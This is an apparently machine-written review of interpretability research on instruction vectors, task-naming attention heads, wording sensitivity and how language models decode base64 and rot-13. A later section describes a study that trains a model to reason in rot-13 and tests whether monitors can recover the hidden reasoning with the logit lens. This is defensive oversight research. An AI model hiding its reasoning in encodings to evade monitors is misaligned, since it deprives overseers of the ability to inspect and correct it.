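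Measuring effects by reciprocal rank can also create superadditivity. Suppose the correct answer is in hundredth place and either patch alone would lift it to tenth. Each patch then has an effect of 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09. If the two together lift the answer to first place, their joint effect is 0.99, although each patch has only divided the rank by ten. Logits don't have this problem, and the colour task shows superadditivity in logits too. In the base 1B model, restoring layers 6 and 14 together raised the correct answer's logit by 1.15, while restoring layer 6 alone raised it by 0.55 and layer 14 alone by at most 0.37.

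Bigoulaeva and colleagues report a statistically significant result for every model and task, but their test doesn't support such a general claim. It covers only the ten strongest settings per task, scores each sample as true or false, and counts ties as true. The t statistics are around −1,000 or lower, but a test of 100 true-or-false scores against 0.5 can't produce one larger than about 50 in size unless all the scores are the same. The reported values fit a comparison with 50 rather than 0.5, as if someone had confused a percentage with a proportion. If so, the t statistic for layers 3 and 7 in the supervised 1B model implies that the inequality held for only 39 of 100 samples.

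For antonyms in that model, layer 3 alone had an effect of 0.14, and no pair of layers had a larger effect. Superadditivity therefore seems to occur in some tasks, but it hasn't been shown for all instruction vectors.

Even occasional superadditivity complicates the comparison of heads. Davidson and colleagues scored heads one at a time. If following instructions depends more on combinations of heads, their list of instruction heads may omit important ones.

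### Does the vector select the later pathway?

Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that an instruction vector acts as a "circuit selector". In their account, early layers process different instructions with largely the same heads, and the resulting vector determines which heads process the input later.

Patching one component at a time could be misleading if components interact, so they traced routes through the model without intervening. A feed-forward layer becomes a simple linear calculation once one knows which of its units are active for a given input. For a common type of unit, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative, this is

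W₂ D W₁ x,

where x is the vector entering the layer, W₁ and W₂ are its weights, and D has a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. If one also holds the attention weights and the rescaling factors fixed, as in an attribution graph, the whole model becomes a sum of paths. At each layer a path either stays at its token position or moves through one of the H attention heads, and it then passes through the feed-forward part or around it. That makes 2(H + 1) options per layer, and far too many paths overall.

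To make the search manageable, the researchers imposed several restrictions:

- They followed each head only to the token it attended to most, with smaller checks using the top two or three.
- They kept a path only if its own contribution ranked the correct answer within about the top 100 tokens.
- They treated each linear calculation as valid only for inputs very close to the one they had run.
- They studied only the 1B models, because the method needs a lot of memory.

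The end of the instruction was usually the most common starting point for the surviving paths. The flying task was an exception. Its instruction reads "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." Most paths started at the first full stop, where the question is complete and only the answer format is missing. This fits the idea that the model sums up an instruction as soon as it can.

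For three of the four tasks, nearly the same heads were active on these paths in the earliest layers, while the heads in later layers differed. This is the main evidence for selection. However, the researchers kept paths according to how strongly they promoted the correct answer, and "colder" and "hot" are different answers, so some differences in the later heads would appear even if the instruction vector selected nothing.

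The later layers are also where the results depend more on the search settings. Following two attended tokens per head instead of one left the set of active heads in layers 0 and 1 largely unchanged, with an overlap of 0.81–0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. In layers 14 and 15, the overlap was only 0.24–0.48. (Going from two tokens to three changed less.)

The tracing involves no intervention, so it can show that different instructions are associated with different later heads, but not that the vector causes the change. A direct test would insert the antonym vector into a comparative prompt and check whether the later heads switch to the antonym pattern along with the answer.

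### What instruction tuning adds

A linear probe could identify the model's task from the instruction vector with over 98% accuracy, even though the instructions came in 200 different wordings. This worked in both base and tuned models. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that base models already form instruction vectors, and that tuning enables these vectors to select a circuit.

The patching results give mixed support for the second half of that conclusion. Here are the strongest effects in the 1B models, by both measures:

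| Task | Reciprocal rank: base | Supervised | Preference-tuned | Logit: base | Supervised | Preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | −5.42 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| Comparative | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | −5.94 | 1.46 | 2.11 |
| Colour | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 1.15 | 3.15 | 3.04 |
| Can it fly? | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.40 | 4.18 | 3.73 |

Tuning makes a large difference when measured by logits, but by rank the base model benefits at least as much from its own instruction vectors as the tuned models do from theirs. A patch can improve the correct answer's rank while lowering its logit if it lowers the logits of competing answers even more. Bigoulaeva and colleagues rely mainly on rank because a patch can also raise all logits together without favouring any answer. By rank, there is little sign that a base model's vectors lack something essential.

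Davidson and colleagues offer better evidence that tuning changes the representation. In OLMo-2 7B, function vectors from instructions became more effective after supervised training and again after preference tuning, while a final stage of reinforcement learning added little. But with the five best written instructions per task, the base model already scored 82%, compared with 84% for the supervised version. So at least for simple tasks with well-chosen wording, tuning seems to have changed how the model represents the task much more than whether it can do it.

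They also took function vectors from tuned models and added them to the corresponding base models. This raised accuracy substantially in three of the five base models, nearly to the level that the tuned models reached with the same vectors. In the other two, both small Llama 3.2 models, it had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. Where it worked, the base model's later layers must already have been able to carry out the task when given a suitable signal. Tuning may therefore mainly improve the signal. This is compatible with the view of Bigoulaeva and colleagues if tuning changes the vector rather than the circuits that respond to it.

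Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, found that task vectors also persist when developers train a language model further to handle images. They compared two language models with the vision-language models built from them. Given the same text examples, the vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.95 in one pair of models and 0.89 in the other, compared with 0.58 for vectors of mismatched tasks. Vectors from the language models also worked in the vision-language models, slightly better than the vision-language models' own vectors.

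### Two mechanisms, or one seen at different points?

The case for separate mechanisms rests on the heads that Davidson and colleagues found, but they describe the mechanisms as partly overlapping. They also note that although their method did not find a common representation, they can't prove that none exists.

Luo and colleagues argue that instructions and examples share a representation of the task. They tested six tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and read the whole residual stream at a late token instead of choosing heads. Vectors from either written instructions or text examples could make the model do the task on images. Averaging the two kinds of vector gave good results with fewer examples than example vectors alone needed. These results don't show that the model forms the same representation from both, because two different signals could trigger the same task and their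 average could work too. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in language models, instructions and examples share 73% of lexical task heads, the heads whose output names the task.

These results would be consistent if the model used different heads to identify the task from the prompt but the same later components to carry it out. Identifying the task almost has to work somewhat differently in the two cases, because examples convey it through how inputs relate to answers, while an instruction may convey it in a single word such as "capital". Davidson and colleagues found that the heads common to both lists behave more alike in later layers, which also fits this explanation. But they compared only a few heads, and similar activity in those doesn't show that everything after them is shared.

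Another check could be whether instructions and examples take effect at the same depth in the model. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) estimates the depth at which a model shifts from reading the prompt to carrying out the operation. The method replaces some of the model's activity at different depths and looks for the point where this no longer changes the answer because the model has already read the instruction. The depth was consistent across Llama models. If example prompts produced the same shift at that depth, that would favour a shared later stage, though two separate mechanisms could also start at the same depth.

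Removing components would be a stronger test. Davidson and colleagues scored heads by what their activity restores, which doesn't show whether the model needs them. Researchers could find the components that gather the task from examples and those that later carry it out in example prompts, remove each group, and test both kinds of prompt. The three accounts predict different results:

| Account | Without the gathering components | Without the executing components |
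|---|---|---|
| Separate mechanisms | Only example prompts fail | Only example prompts fail |
| Partly shared | Example prompts fail, instruction prompts get somewhat worse | Example prompts fail, instruction prompts get somewhat worse |
| Separate gathering, shared execution | Only example prompts fail | Both fail about equally |

The experiment would also have to run in reverse, starting from the components that instruction prompts use. It would need to remove components in groups, because backup heads could hide the effect of removing one, and superadditivity (a combined effect larger than the sum of the individual effects) could make each look unimportant on its own. The instructions and examples would also have to produce similar accuracy before any components were removed. Otherwise, the weaker prompt might fail first even if both relied on the same components.

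## Why does one wording succeed where another fails?

"The antonym of push is" and "Given a word, provide its antithesis" require the same operation, but when Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same words with different antonym prompts, its accuracy varied by up to a factor of four. To explain such gaps, they studied 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 17 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, forming plurals, translating words, and naming the capital of a country or the company behind a product. Each task had five or six written instructions and also prompts made from different numbers of worked examples.

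One explanation is that different prompts for a task activate mostly the same attention heads, but not equally strongly. When the activation is too weak, the model does something else with the input.

### Heads that name the task

Yang and colleagues identified these heads, the lexical task heads, by using the logit lens to read each head's output at the last token as words. They then compared the top ten tokens with a list of words describing the task. The list for antonyms includes "opposite", "opposing", "reverse" and the Chinese character 反. A head is a lexical task head for one style of prompt (instructions or examples) if at least one of its top ten tokens is on the list for at least 10% of the prompts in that style. They compared the two styles using only prompts that the model answered correctly.

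Here are some readouts from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which supplied most of the results:

| Prompt | Head | Among its top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The antonym of push is | Layer 13, head 22 | opposite, reverse |
| dog: dogs; shoe: shoes; mouse: | Layer 13, head 22 | multiple, extended |
| The capital city of Japan is | Layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
| England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan: | Layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
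| The company that produces Mini E is | Layer 16, head 25 | companies, firms |

The second head produces "cities" for capitals even when the prompt contains only examples and never mentions a city. But neither head is specific to one task. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises giving attention heads fixed names, partly because one head can do several jobs. "Lexical task head" therefore best describes a role that a head plays in a particular task.

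The average overlap of 73% between instructions and examples is compatible with the low overlap that Davidson and colleagues reported, because the lexical task heads are largely different from the 20 heads that Yang and colleagues found in the same model with the function-vector method. The model seems to have at least two kinds of task representation.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the heads do the same thing in both styles by averaging the heads' outputs over many prompts, scaling the averages up, and inserting them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Averages from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not, even though the two tasks share some heads. The intervention recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so for some tasks most of what the model needs must come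 from somewhere else.

Base models had fewer lexical task heads than tuned models on most tasks, but largely in the same places and with comparable effects.

### From the name of a task to the answer

Other heads, which Yang and colleagues call retrieval heads, produce the answer. The researchers identify them by the same rule, with the correct answer in place of the task words. For Japan, retrieval heads might produce "Tokyo", "Japanese" and "kimonos". The researchers propose that the lexical task heads determine which of these associations the retrieval heads favour. As they scaled up the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads had the right answer among their top tokens, and those heads added more to that answer's logit.

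Earlier work on how models recall facts found a related division. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "subject heads", which bring up facts about the subject even when the prompt doesn't ask for them, and "relation heads", which bring up many possible answers of the requested type. Their contributions add up. A small example with invented logits shows why the strength of the task signal, s, could matter so much:

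| Candidate | From "Japan" | From the task | Total at s = 0.25 | Total at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 2 | 2s | 2.5 | 4 |
| Japanese | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Paris | 0 | 2s | 0.5 | 2 |

"Tokyo" overtakes "Japanese" when s passes 0.5. Below that point the model gives the wrong answer, even though it has the fact and has partly recognised the task. Lexical task heads work somewhat differently, since they mainly change what the retrieval heads retrieve and don't supply candidate answers themselves, but they could produce a threshold in the same way.

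### Does a stronger signal cause success?

Yang and colleagues first compared prompts that succeeded with prompts that failed. The successful ones activated more of the shared heads, and those heads had larger outputs on average. The researchers then varied the number of worked examples. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the strength of the heads' output.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Each data point is a number of examples, and adding examples changes much else in the model, including the function vector. Something else could improve the answer while the heads also become more active. A head with a large output also may not help. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some heads associated with a task work against the correct answer, and that the same components can help in one task and hurt in another. Those heads were found with the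 function-vector method, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason not to treat the size of a head's output as a measure of how much it supports the correct answer.

The repair experiment is better evidence. Yang and colleagues took failed prompts and replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. This corrected some of the answers. Because the wording stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the heads' activity.

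However, the researchers had selected only prompts that failed, so accuracy started at zero and the intervention could not lower it. A useful follow-up would measure how often the same scaling breaks a prompt that already works. The remaining failures could also have other causes, such as a fact missing from the model.

The experiment also shows what the heads can restore, but not whether the model depends on them. Two other studies removed heads, though not ones chosen by this method. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) separates heads that recognise the task from heads that steer towards the correct answer. Removing the first group made task recognition collapse, while removing the second mainly reduced accuracy. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) quotes Gurnee and colleagues as finding that some heads relay word-like content between positions, and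 that removing these heads selectively disrupts behaviours that depend on the relay. Both results make it more plausible that a separate task signal exists and matters, but they don't show that lexical task heads carry it.

### Too much of a signal

A stronger signal helps only up to a point. Yang and colleagues found heads whose outputs read as "Python" or "JavaScript" and scaled them up on 164 programming problems. In one example, the prompt contained the first line of a JavaScript function:

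| Scaling of the "Python" heads | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary JavaScript |
| 6 | Python |
| 10 | The word "Python" over and over |

At a moderate intervention strength, the model switched to Python 90% of the time. In the example, though, it wrote the Python inside JavaScript comments, so the file's original language still affected its output. The opposite intervention produced JavaScript inside Python comments. The heads apparently introduced the second language while other parts of the model kept using the first.

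At the highest setting, the model stopped doing the task and repeated its name instead. That setting is far outside normal use, so an emphatic prompt may not have the same effect.

### The Bluesmobile

The Bluesmobile is the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, and it is a Dodge. When the task is to name a product's maker, a model may give the name of the film instead, which Yang and colleagues attribute to a task signal too weak to overcome free association. They also found a second kind of error, using this prompt:

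Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:

The model answered "America". The second example, the Hwasong-6 missile, fits both "name the producer" and "name the country", because North Korea is both its producer and its country of origin. "America" is a sensible answer if the task is "name the country".

Yang and colleagues tested whether the competing task was active inside the model by comparing prompts containing the missile with prompts whose examples were clear, such as "Gmail: Google". The ambiguous prompts activated fewer lexical task heads for producers, and less strongly, while the heads for countries became more active. Both changes may come partly from heads that switch from producers to countries. Layer 16, head 25, for example, produces "companies" in the producer task and "countries" in a task about national parks.

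A second test used lists of numbers. In the clear version, the examples were [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, so the rule had to be "choose the even number". In the ambiguous version, [4, 3] → 4 replaced the second example, so "choose the first number" also fitted. The model chose the even number 94% of the time in the clear version and never in the ambiguous one, where the heads for "first" were also more active.

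But "failure" is slightly too strong a word here, because nothing in the ambiguous prompt favours "even" over "first", and a person might well choose the first number too. It is also doubtful that the heads identified with choosing even numbers are labelled correctly, because they produced words such as "pair", "two" and "duo", which could describe a list of two numbers.

Models can partly overcome ambiguous examples. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) tested a past-tense task in which many of the example verbs, such as "cut", look the same in the present and past. Those examples also fit the task of copying the input, and most of the model's wrong answers were copies. When the model overcame the ambiguity, it relied on the clear examples, whose representations changed in response to the ambiguous ones and then overrode them. Wang and colleagues found that function-vector heads tend to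 attend more to clear examples, and this effect can be large. In past-tense prompts with three clear examples out of ten, the clear ones' share of attention rose from 32% to 61% when information could pass between examples.

This can hardly happen in the Bluesmobile prompt. The clear example, "Siri: Apple", comes first, and attention only reaches backwards, so its representation can't change in response to the missile example. If the mechanism is the same for this task, putting the missile first and Siri second should make "Dodge" more likely. The heads' tendency to favour recent examples would also help. None of these studies tested that order.

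### Several tasks at once

Two tasks can also be active at the same time. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B prompts that mixed examples of several tasks, with 20 examples of each in random order. In one mixture, the examples showed sums written as numerals, in English, in French or in Spanish. On the input "91 + 83", Llama 3 70B assigned the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%. In every mixture they tried, every model gave at least two tasks a noticeable share of the probability.

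The Bayesian account of prompting can be applied here with tasks in the place of concepts, so that the model's output probabilities are a smooth mixture across tasks. A model that always writes its most probable token turns this mixture into a sharp choice. If "Dodge" has a probability of 0.45 and "America" 0.40, the model answers "Dodge". If a small change in the prompt moves six percentage points from "Dodge" to "America", the model answers "America", and its answer will switch in the same way for every input with a similar balance. This could explain how a minor rewording produces a large drop in accuracy.

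The mixing is also visible inside the model. In Llama 3 8B, task vectors from mixed prompts lay between the vectors of the separate tasks, roughly in proportion to the number of examples. Xiong and colleagues then built their own blends,

v = λ v(task 1) + (1 − λ) v(task 2),

and inserted them into prompts without examples. The model gave probability to both answers, but it also gave more to irrelevant ones than it did with real mixed prompts, and the balance followed λ less closely. So blending vectors reproduces the effect without fully accounting for it.

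A language model can handle several tasks at once without being trained on prompts that mix them. Xiong and colleagues trained a small model on one task at a time. When half of the examples in a prompt gave the second character of a string and half gave the sixth, the model divided its probability about equally between the two answers. Among Qwen 1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones generally handled more tasks at once, and their probabilities matched the mix of examples in the prompt more closely.

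However, the mixture rarely lasts into a long answer. The model tends to settle on one task after the first token. For example, if it writes the first word of a sum in French, the rest will probably be in French too.

### How far does the account reach?

The word lists are an obvious weak point because the researchers chose them by hand. As a check, they had three other language models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4.2 Beta) write lists, and found a comparable set of heads with those. Many of the matches are unlikely to be coincidences. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so ten random tokens would include one from a list of 20 less than 0.2% of the time.

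A bigger concern is that some heads may just be copying from the prompt. Given "The antonym of push is", two late heads produce "ant" and "Ant", which may only repeat the start of "antonym". A head that does this would look more active whenever the instruction contains the right word. Example prompts don't have this problem, so heads found with both prompt styles are better evidence of a task representation than heads found only with instructions.

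The opposite error is to miss heads whose representation of the task doesn't correspond to any words. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) gives good reason to take it seriously. Nadaf built vectors for 12 tasks in six models from the difference in average activity between prompts with examples and prompts without. Some vectors made the model do the task over 90% of the time but were incoherent when decoded into words. They also carried over well between wordings. In Gemma 2 9B, the vector for plurals lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy when Nadaf built it from one wording and tested it on another.

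That supports half of the lexical account and weakens the other half. The model does seem to form much the same task signal from different wordings, at least for easy tasks, but a readout in words can miss it. A prompt might then fail because an unreadable signal was weak, while its lexical task heads looked normal. (Nadaf's measurements looked mainly for the correct answers in the readouts, so they don't rule out task words in the output of individual heads.)

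The tasks are also simple enough to describe in a word or two. Yang and colleagues did try three two-step tasks, such as going from a park to its country and then to that country's capital. They found separate "country" and "capital" heads, and activating both recovered 12–50% of performance. It isn't clear what words would describe a task like "choose the even number unless the list is sorted", or whether any head would produce them.

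### What it would predict for "decode"

None of the 17 tasks involves decoding a string, so what follows is an untested prediction. Suppose someone gives a model the same ciphertext with three different requests. On the lexical account, one would expect something like this:

| Request | Signal for decoding | Likely competitors |
|---|---|---|
| "Decode this" | Strong, from heads that read as "decode" or "decipher" | Explaining what the code is |
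| "Decrypt this" | Strong for a cipher, weaker for base64 | Discussing keys and encryption |
| "What does this say?" | Weak, since no word names the operation | Translating, summarising, or answering the hidden question |

The middle row depends on which code is used, because base64 isn't encryption and has no key. "Decrypt" should therefore work relatively better on rot-13 than on base64, while "decode" should work for both.

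The string itself may reduce these differences. In most of the ambiguous prompts that Wang and colleagues studied, the examples determined which task the model performed, but in the capitalisation tasks the new input was decisive. An equals sign at the end of a base64 string is a similarly useful and fairly strong clue. Rot-13 text has no such marker, so wording may matter more there.

To test whether the failure comes from a weak task signal, researchers could average the outputs of the relevant attention heads over "Decode this" prompts with other strings, then insert those averages into a "What does this say?" prompt that had failed. If the model then decoded the string, but did not when given averages from "Count the characters" prompts, a weak task signal would be a good explanation. They should measure the heads before the model writes its first token, because by the time it has written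 "This looks like base64", it may already be on course to describe the string.

Strengthening the signal for "decode" can't supply a routine the model lacks, and neither can a function vector. If the model has a routine for rot-13 but not for rot-12, a stronger signal might fix a badly worded rot-13 prompt and do nothing for rot-12. If it helped equally with both, the model must have had a more general decoding skill than was apparent from its ordinary answers.

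## What happens inside a model when it decodes a string?

A signal for "decode" helps only if later parts of the model can do the decoding. Researchers know much less about those parts than about the signal. To get from a coded string to readable text, a decoder has to:

1. notice that the string isn't ordinary text
2. identify the code, including the number of places if it is a shift cipher
3. split the tokens into characters
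4. map the coded characters to plain ones
5. assemble the results into words.

A person working with pencil and paper would take these steps in order, but a model doesn't have to. If a coded fragment is common enough in the training data, the model might map it directly to its meaning and skip steps 3 and 4. A prompt such as "decode this base64" also provides the results of the first two steps.

### Tokens cut across the code's units

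Base64 works in groups of four characters. These are the groups in the string for "What is 2 + 3?":

| Group | V2hh | dCBp | cyAy | ICsg | Mz8= |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | "Wha" | "t i" | "s 2" | " + " | "3?" |

A tokeniser ignores these groups and joins characters that often occur together in its training text. Tokenisers differ between models, but one could split the string like this (the split is invented):

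V · 2 · hhd · CB · pc · yAy · ICs · g · Mz · 8 · =

The token "hhd" contains the end of one group and the start of the next. To recover "What", the model needs the first three tokens and two of the six bits that the C in "CB" stands for. The groups also cut across words. For example, "dCBp" encodes the last letter of "What", a space and the first letter of "is", so a model that decoded every group perfectly would still have to join the pieces into words.

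Rot-13 replaces one letter at a time, so it has no groups to keep track of. But a test message in *Embers of Autoregression* contains the word "principles", which becomes "cevapvcyrf". The English word is probably a single token in most models, while the ciphertext might split into

ce · v · ap · vc · yr · f.

The model then has to find ten letters in six tokens, shift each one, and put together a word that it normally handles whole.

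### Recognising base64

The best evidence on recognition comes from a very small model. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a transformer with only one layer and used sparse autoencoders of different sizes to split its activity into features. With room for 512 features, the autoencoder found a single one for base64, which seemed to respond to every token of a base64 string. With 4,096, it found three that together covered about the same ground:

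| Feature | Responds mostly to |
|---|---|
| A/1/2357 | Letters in base64 strings |
| A/1/2364 | Digits in base64 strings |
| A/1/1544 | Base64 strings that encode ordinary text |

Letters and digits have separate features because of how the tokeniser splits strings. It merges neighbouring digits into one token, so "Bq89mp" becomes Bq, 89 and mp, and the token after a digit token can't be another digit. The two features promote largely the same next tokens, but the digit feature promotes digits much less.

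The third feature, A/1/1544, took longer to explain. One clue was that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. Bricken and colleagues then decoded the strings that activated each of the three features most. Only the strings for A/1/1544 contained stretches of readable text.

A model could tell such strings apart without decoding a single letter, even though it looks as if it had read the text, because base64-encoded English has a simpler pattern it could pick up on. Every basic English character has a byte that starts with a 0. The first character of each base64 group encodes the first six bits of a byte, so for English text it always comes from the first half of the 64-character list (A–Z and a–f). The groups in our string begin with V, d, c, I and M. For compressed images or encryption keys, the first character would come from the other half about as often.

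The base64 features also made base64-like tokens more likely to come next, which helps a model continue a base64 string. To decode the string, the model has to write English instead.

There are good reasons to think the letter feature is real. Bricken and colleagues found a close match (correlation 0.85) in a second model trained from a different random start, and no single neuron corresponded to the feature. Hexadecimal, another code for data, had its own feature, so this small model already distinguished between two codes. The number three has no special significance, though, because there were many more base64 features in the set of 16,384.

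A larger model could use different features to recognise a base64 string and the word "base64". Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, lists one in layer 11 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that is labelled as responding to strings of characters typical of base64. It lists another in layer 17 of the base model with the label "references to base64 encoding". The labels may be wrong, because language models wrote them and neither entry lists any text that activates the feature, but they illustrate the distinction. In the prompt "Decode this base64: V2hhdCBp…", a feature for mentions of base64 should respond to the request, and a feature for base64 strings should respond to the text that follows. The model has to connect the two. If the prompt contains only the string, the model has only the second feature to work with.

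### From tokens to letters

In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) studied how models get from a token to its letters in ordinary words. They gave four models, each with about seven billion parameters, three solved examples and asked them to spell single tokens such as "libert". Llama 3 8B spelled 94% of its tokens correctly, while another model, Amber, spelled only 59% correctly.

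They then trained probes on the embedding, the vector that a token has before the first layer. In the three models with large vocabularies, the probes identified the first letter over 80% of the time but did steadily worse on later letters. These results needed a more flexible classifier because linear probes failed. The full spelling doesn't seem to be available in the embedding, so the model has to compute much of it later.

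Hiraoka and Inui used probes to identify the letter that the model was about to write. The probes' accuracy was fairly good in the early layers, usually dipped, and then rose sharply at what they call the "breakthrough" layer. In Llama 3 8B, this layer was a little less than halfway through the model. In three of the four models, attention to the token being spelled was also highest at this layer, which suggests that the model goes back to the token to get each letter.

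This evidence applies better to letter-by-letter decoding than to direct decoding. The probes read the position just before each letter appears, so their success in late layers partly reflects that the model is about to write that letter. A model that turns "Fgnl" straight into "Stay" never writes the cipher letters out, and the probes don't show whether it spells them internally. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that spelling is itself a learned task, and that learning it doesn't carry over to unfamiliar tasks such as spelling backwards.

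*SubTokenTest* (2026) comes a little closer to ciphertext because its strings included random letters. It trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict how often each character occurred in a string, using the state at the string's last token. Accuracy rose quickly in the first two or three layers for every kind of string. In deeper layers, it rose again for typos, symbols and random letters but stayed about the same for normal words. The model may therefore further process the characters of strings it can't treat as familiar words.

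But the probes predicted only letter counts and didn't measure letter order, which is at least as important as the letters' identity. "Fgnl" and "lngF" contain the same letters, and a decoder that confused them would produce "yatS" instead of "Stay".

Ciphertext may also lack the clues to spelling that ordinary tokens provide. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) considered whether models learn about spelling partly from grammar, since English adverbs tend to end in "y". A fragment such as "vc" in "cevapvcyrf" has no grammatical role that could hint at its letters.

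### Looking for the mapping

There is least evidence about the central step of decoding, turning coded characters into plain ones. In the closest experiment, *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced whole words rather than letters. They asked models to classify product reviews as positive or negative after swapping many of the words for others. In the consistent version, every "school" might become "apple". In the inconsistent version, each "school" became a different random word, so there was no code to work out.

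With 50 examples, Llama 3.1 8B classified 82.6% of the consistent reviews correctly and 72.5% of the inconsistent ones. To find out why consistent replacement helped, the researchers applied the logit lens just before each swapped word and compared the ranks of the original word and its substitute. In the deeper layers, the original ranked higher at first, but the substitute overtook it after several swaps. The inconsistent reviews showed no such trend.

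Fang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had begun to understand the cipher, though they call the trend weak. Repetition could also explain it. A model that has seen "apple" many times will tend to predict it again, even if it hasn't connected "apple" with "school". The comparison with the inconsistent version doesn't rule this out, because substitutes in that version rarely repeat. The lens also shows the model predicting the coded word, while decoding would require it to recover the original. The researchers tried more advanced methods, including Patchscopes, which uses a model to put an activation into words, but only the logit lens gave a result.

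### English inside a model that writes rot-13

Traces of plaintext are much clearer in a model trained to reason in encoded text. Fang and Marks asked whether someone monitoring a model could read its reasoning if the model wrote it in a form that people can't follow (*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, 2025).

They first tried to get rot-13 reasoning by prompting. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models to answer questions as simple as "What is the capital of Hawaii?" while reasoning only in rot-13. Some prompts included the letter table and a solved example, with "Paris" written as "Cnevf". None of the four models produced legible rot-13 reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku did, but its weights aren't public, so they couldn't study its activations.

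The four models may have been able to *decode* rot-13 despite this failure. DeepSeek-R1 decoded 73% of the rot-13 texts in CipherBank, the benchmark in which models had to work out the cipher from three examples. Reasoning in rot-13 also requires a model to keep writing in the cipher while it solves a problem, so a prompt can name a code that the model can read without getting the model to reason in it.

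Fang and Marks therefore trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to reason in rot-13. They collected the model's answers, converted the reasoning to rot-13, left the final answers in English, and trained the model on about 85,500 of the results. They tested it on 50 questions that asked for a state capital but identified the state only as the place where a famous person was born or died. For example, a question about the first American woman in space required the model to identify Sally Ride and then California. The model gave the right capital 72% of the time. Allowing for small misspellings, its coded reasoning contained the right person's name in 73.5% of cases and the right state's name in 83.7%.

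While the model was writing a word in rot-13, the logit lens often showed the same word in English. It did so most reliably around layer 58 of the model's 80. Here are parts of the readouts for a question about the US president in 1905:

| Layers read | What the lens showed |
|---|---|
| 40 | "President", "Roosevelt" and "birth", among many unrelated fragments |
| 58, confident readings only | "so figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born" |

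("190" is the first token of "1905".)

Fang and Marks had a small language model turn the readouts into fluent English to recover whole paragraphs. A larger model then graded how closely each paragraph matched the real reasoning, from 0 to 10. Paragraphs from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging over neighbouring layers hardly helped, but leaving out uncertain readouts improved the scores considerably.

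These scores partly reflect the small model's own knowledge and guesses. In the Sally Ride example, the small model's paragraph included her birth year, 1951, which appears in neither the coded reasoning nor the readout. For a question about the Secretary of State in 2009, the readout contained the fragment "Cond", and the small model wrote that Condoleezza Rice held the office. The coded reasoning had named only Hillary Clinton. ("Cond" may have been noise, or a candidate answer the model represented internally but didn't write down.) The readouts are therefore better evidence of what was inside the model than the small model's paragraphs are.

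Fang and Marks also used a second method to look for related concepts. They saved the model's activity for a name such as "Sally Ride", subtracted its activity for random words, and compared the result with its activity during the coded reasoning. The similarity was highest near coded mentions of the name, most clearly around layer 20. So the concept seems to be detectable many layers before the English word is most readable. This would fit a model that determines what to say, forms the English word, and converts it to rot-13 in the last layers.

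That is encoding, though, and decoding is the reverse. The model has to use its earlier coded reasoning to continue, but it may be able to do so without decoding it. When the model wrote "Ebbfriryg", its activity already contained "Roosevelt", and attention heads at later positions could read the name from that activity. This wouldn't work for a rot-13 message from a user, because the model never had the English version. Fang and Marks didn't test the lens on such messages.

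The training may also have made English unusually easy to find. The researchers point out that a small adjustment to the weights, based on translations of the model's own answers, may favour a solution that keeps its English reasoning largely intact. They also did not change the matrix that converts activity into words, which the lens depends on. A model that developed its own code during training might keep much less of its reasoning in English.

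### What a circuit would have to explain

No one seems to have published a circuit for decoding base64 or a shift cipher, either in a large model or in a small one trained for the purpose, although work on small models is easy to miss. *Base64Bench*, which tests how well models encode and decode base64, suggests that someone else study how they do it internally. The benchmark was inspired by a model's attempt to encode a long key, in which some stretches were exactly right and another had one wrong character. *Base64Bench* suggests that this might be a sign that the model was working algorithmically, but notes that one example can't settle it.

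Gurnee and colleagues' ablation in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is some of the only causal evidence, since removing word-like directions made the model worse at Caesar ciphers. It doesn't show which step of decoding suffered. For each step, a more direct test is easy enough to describe:

| Step | Closest evidence | A direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the string | Base64 features in a one-layer model; none for rot-13 | Suppress the feature and see whether the model still decodes |
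| Identifying the code | Separate features for base64 and hexadecimal | Swap the features and see whether the model applies the wrong code |
| Splitting tokens | Probes on ordinary words and random letters | Patch in one cipher letter and see whether only that letter of the answer changes |
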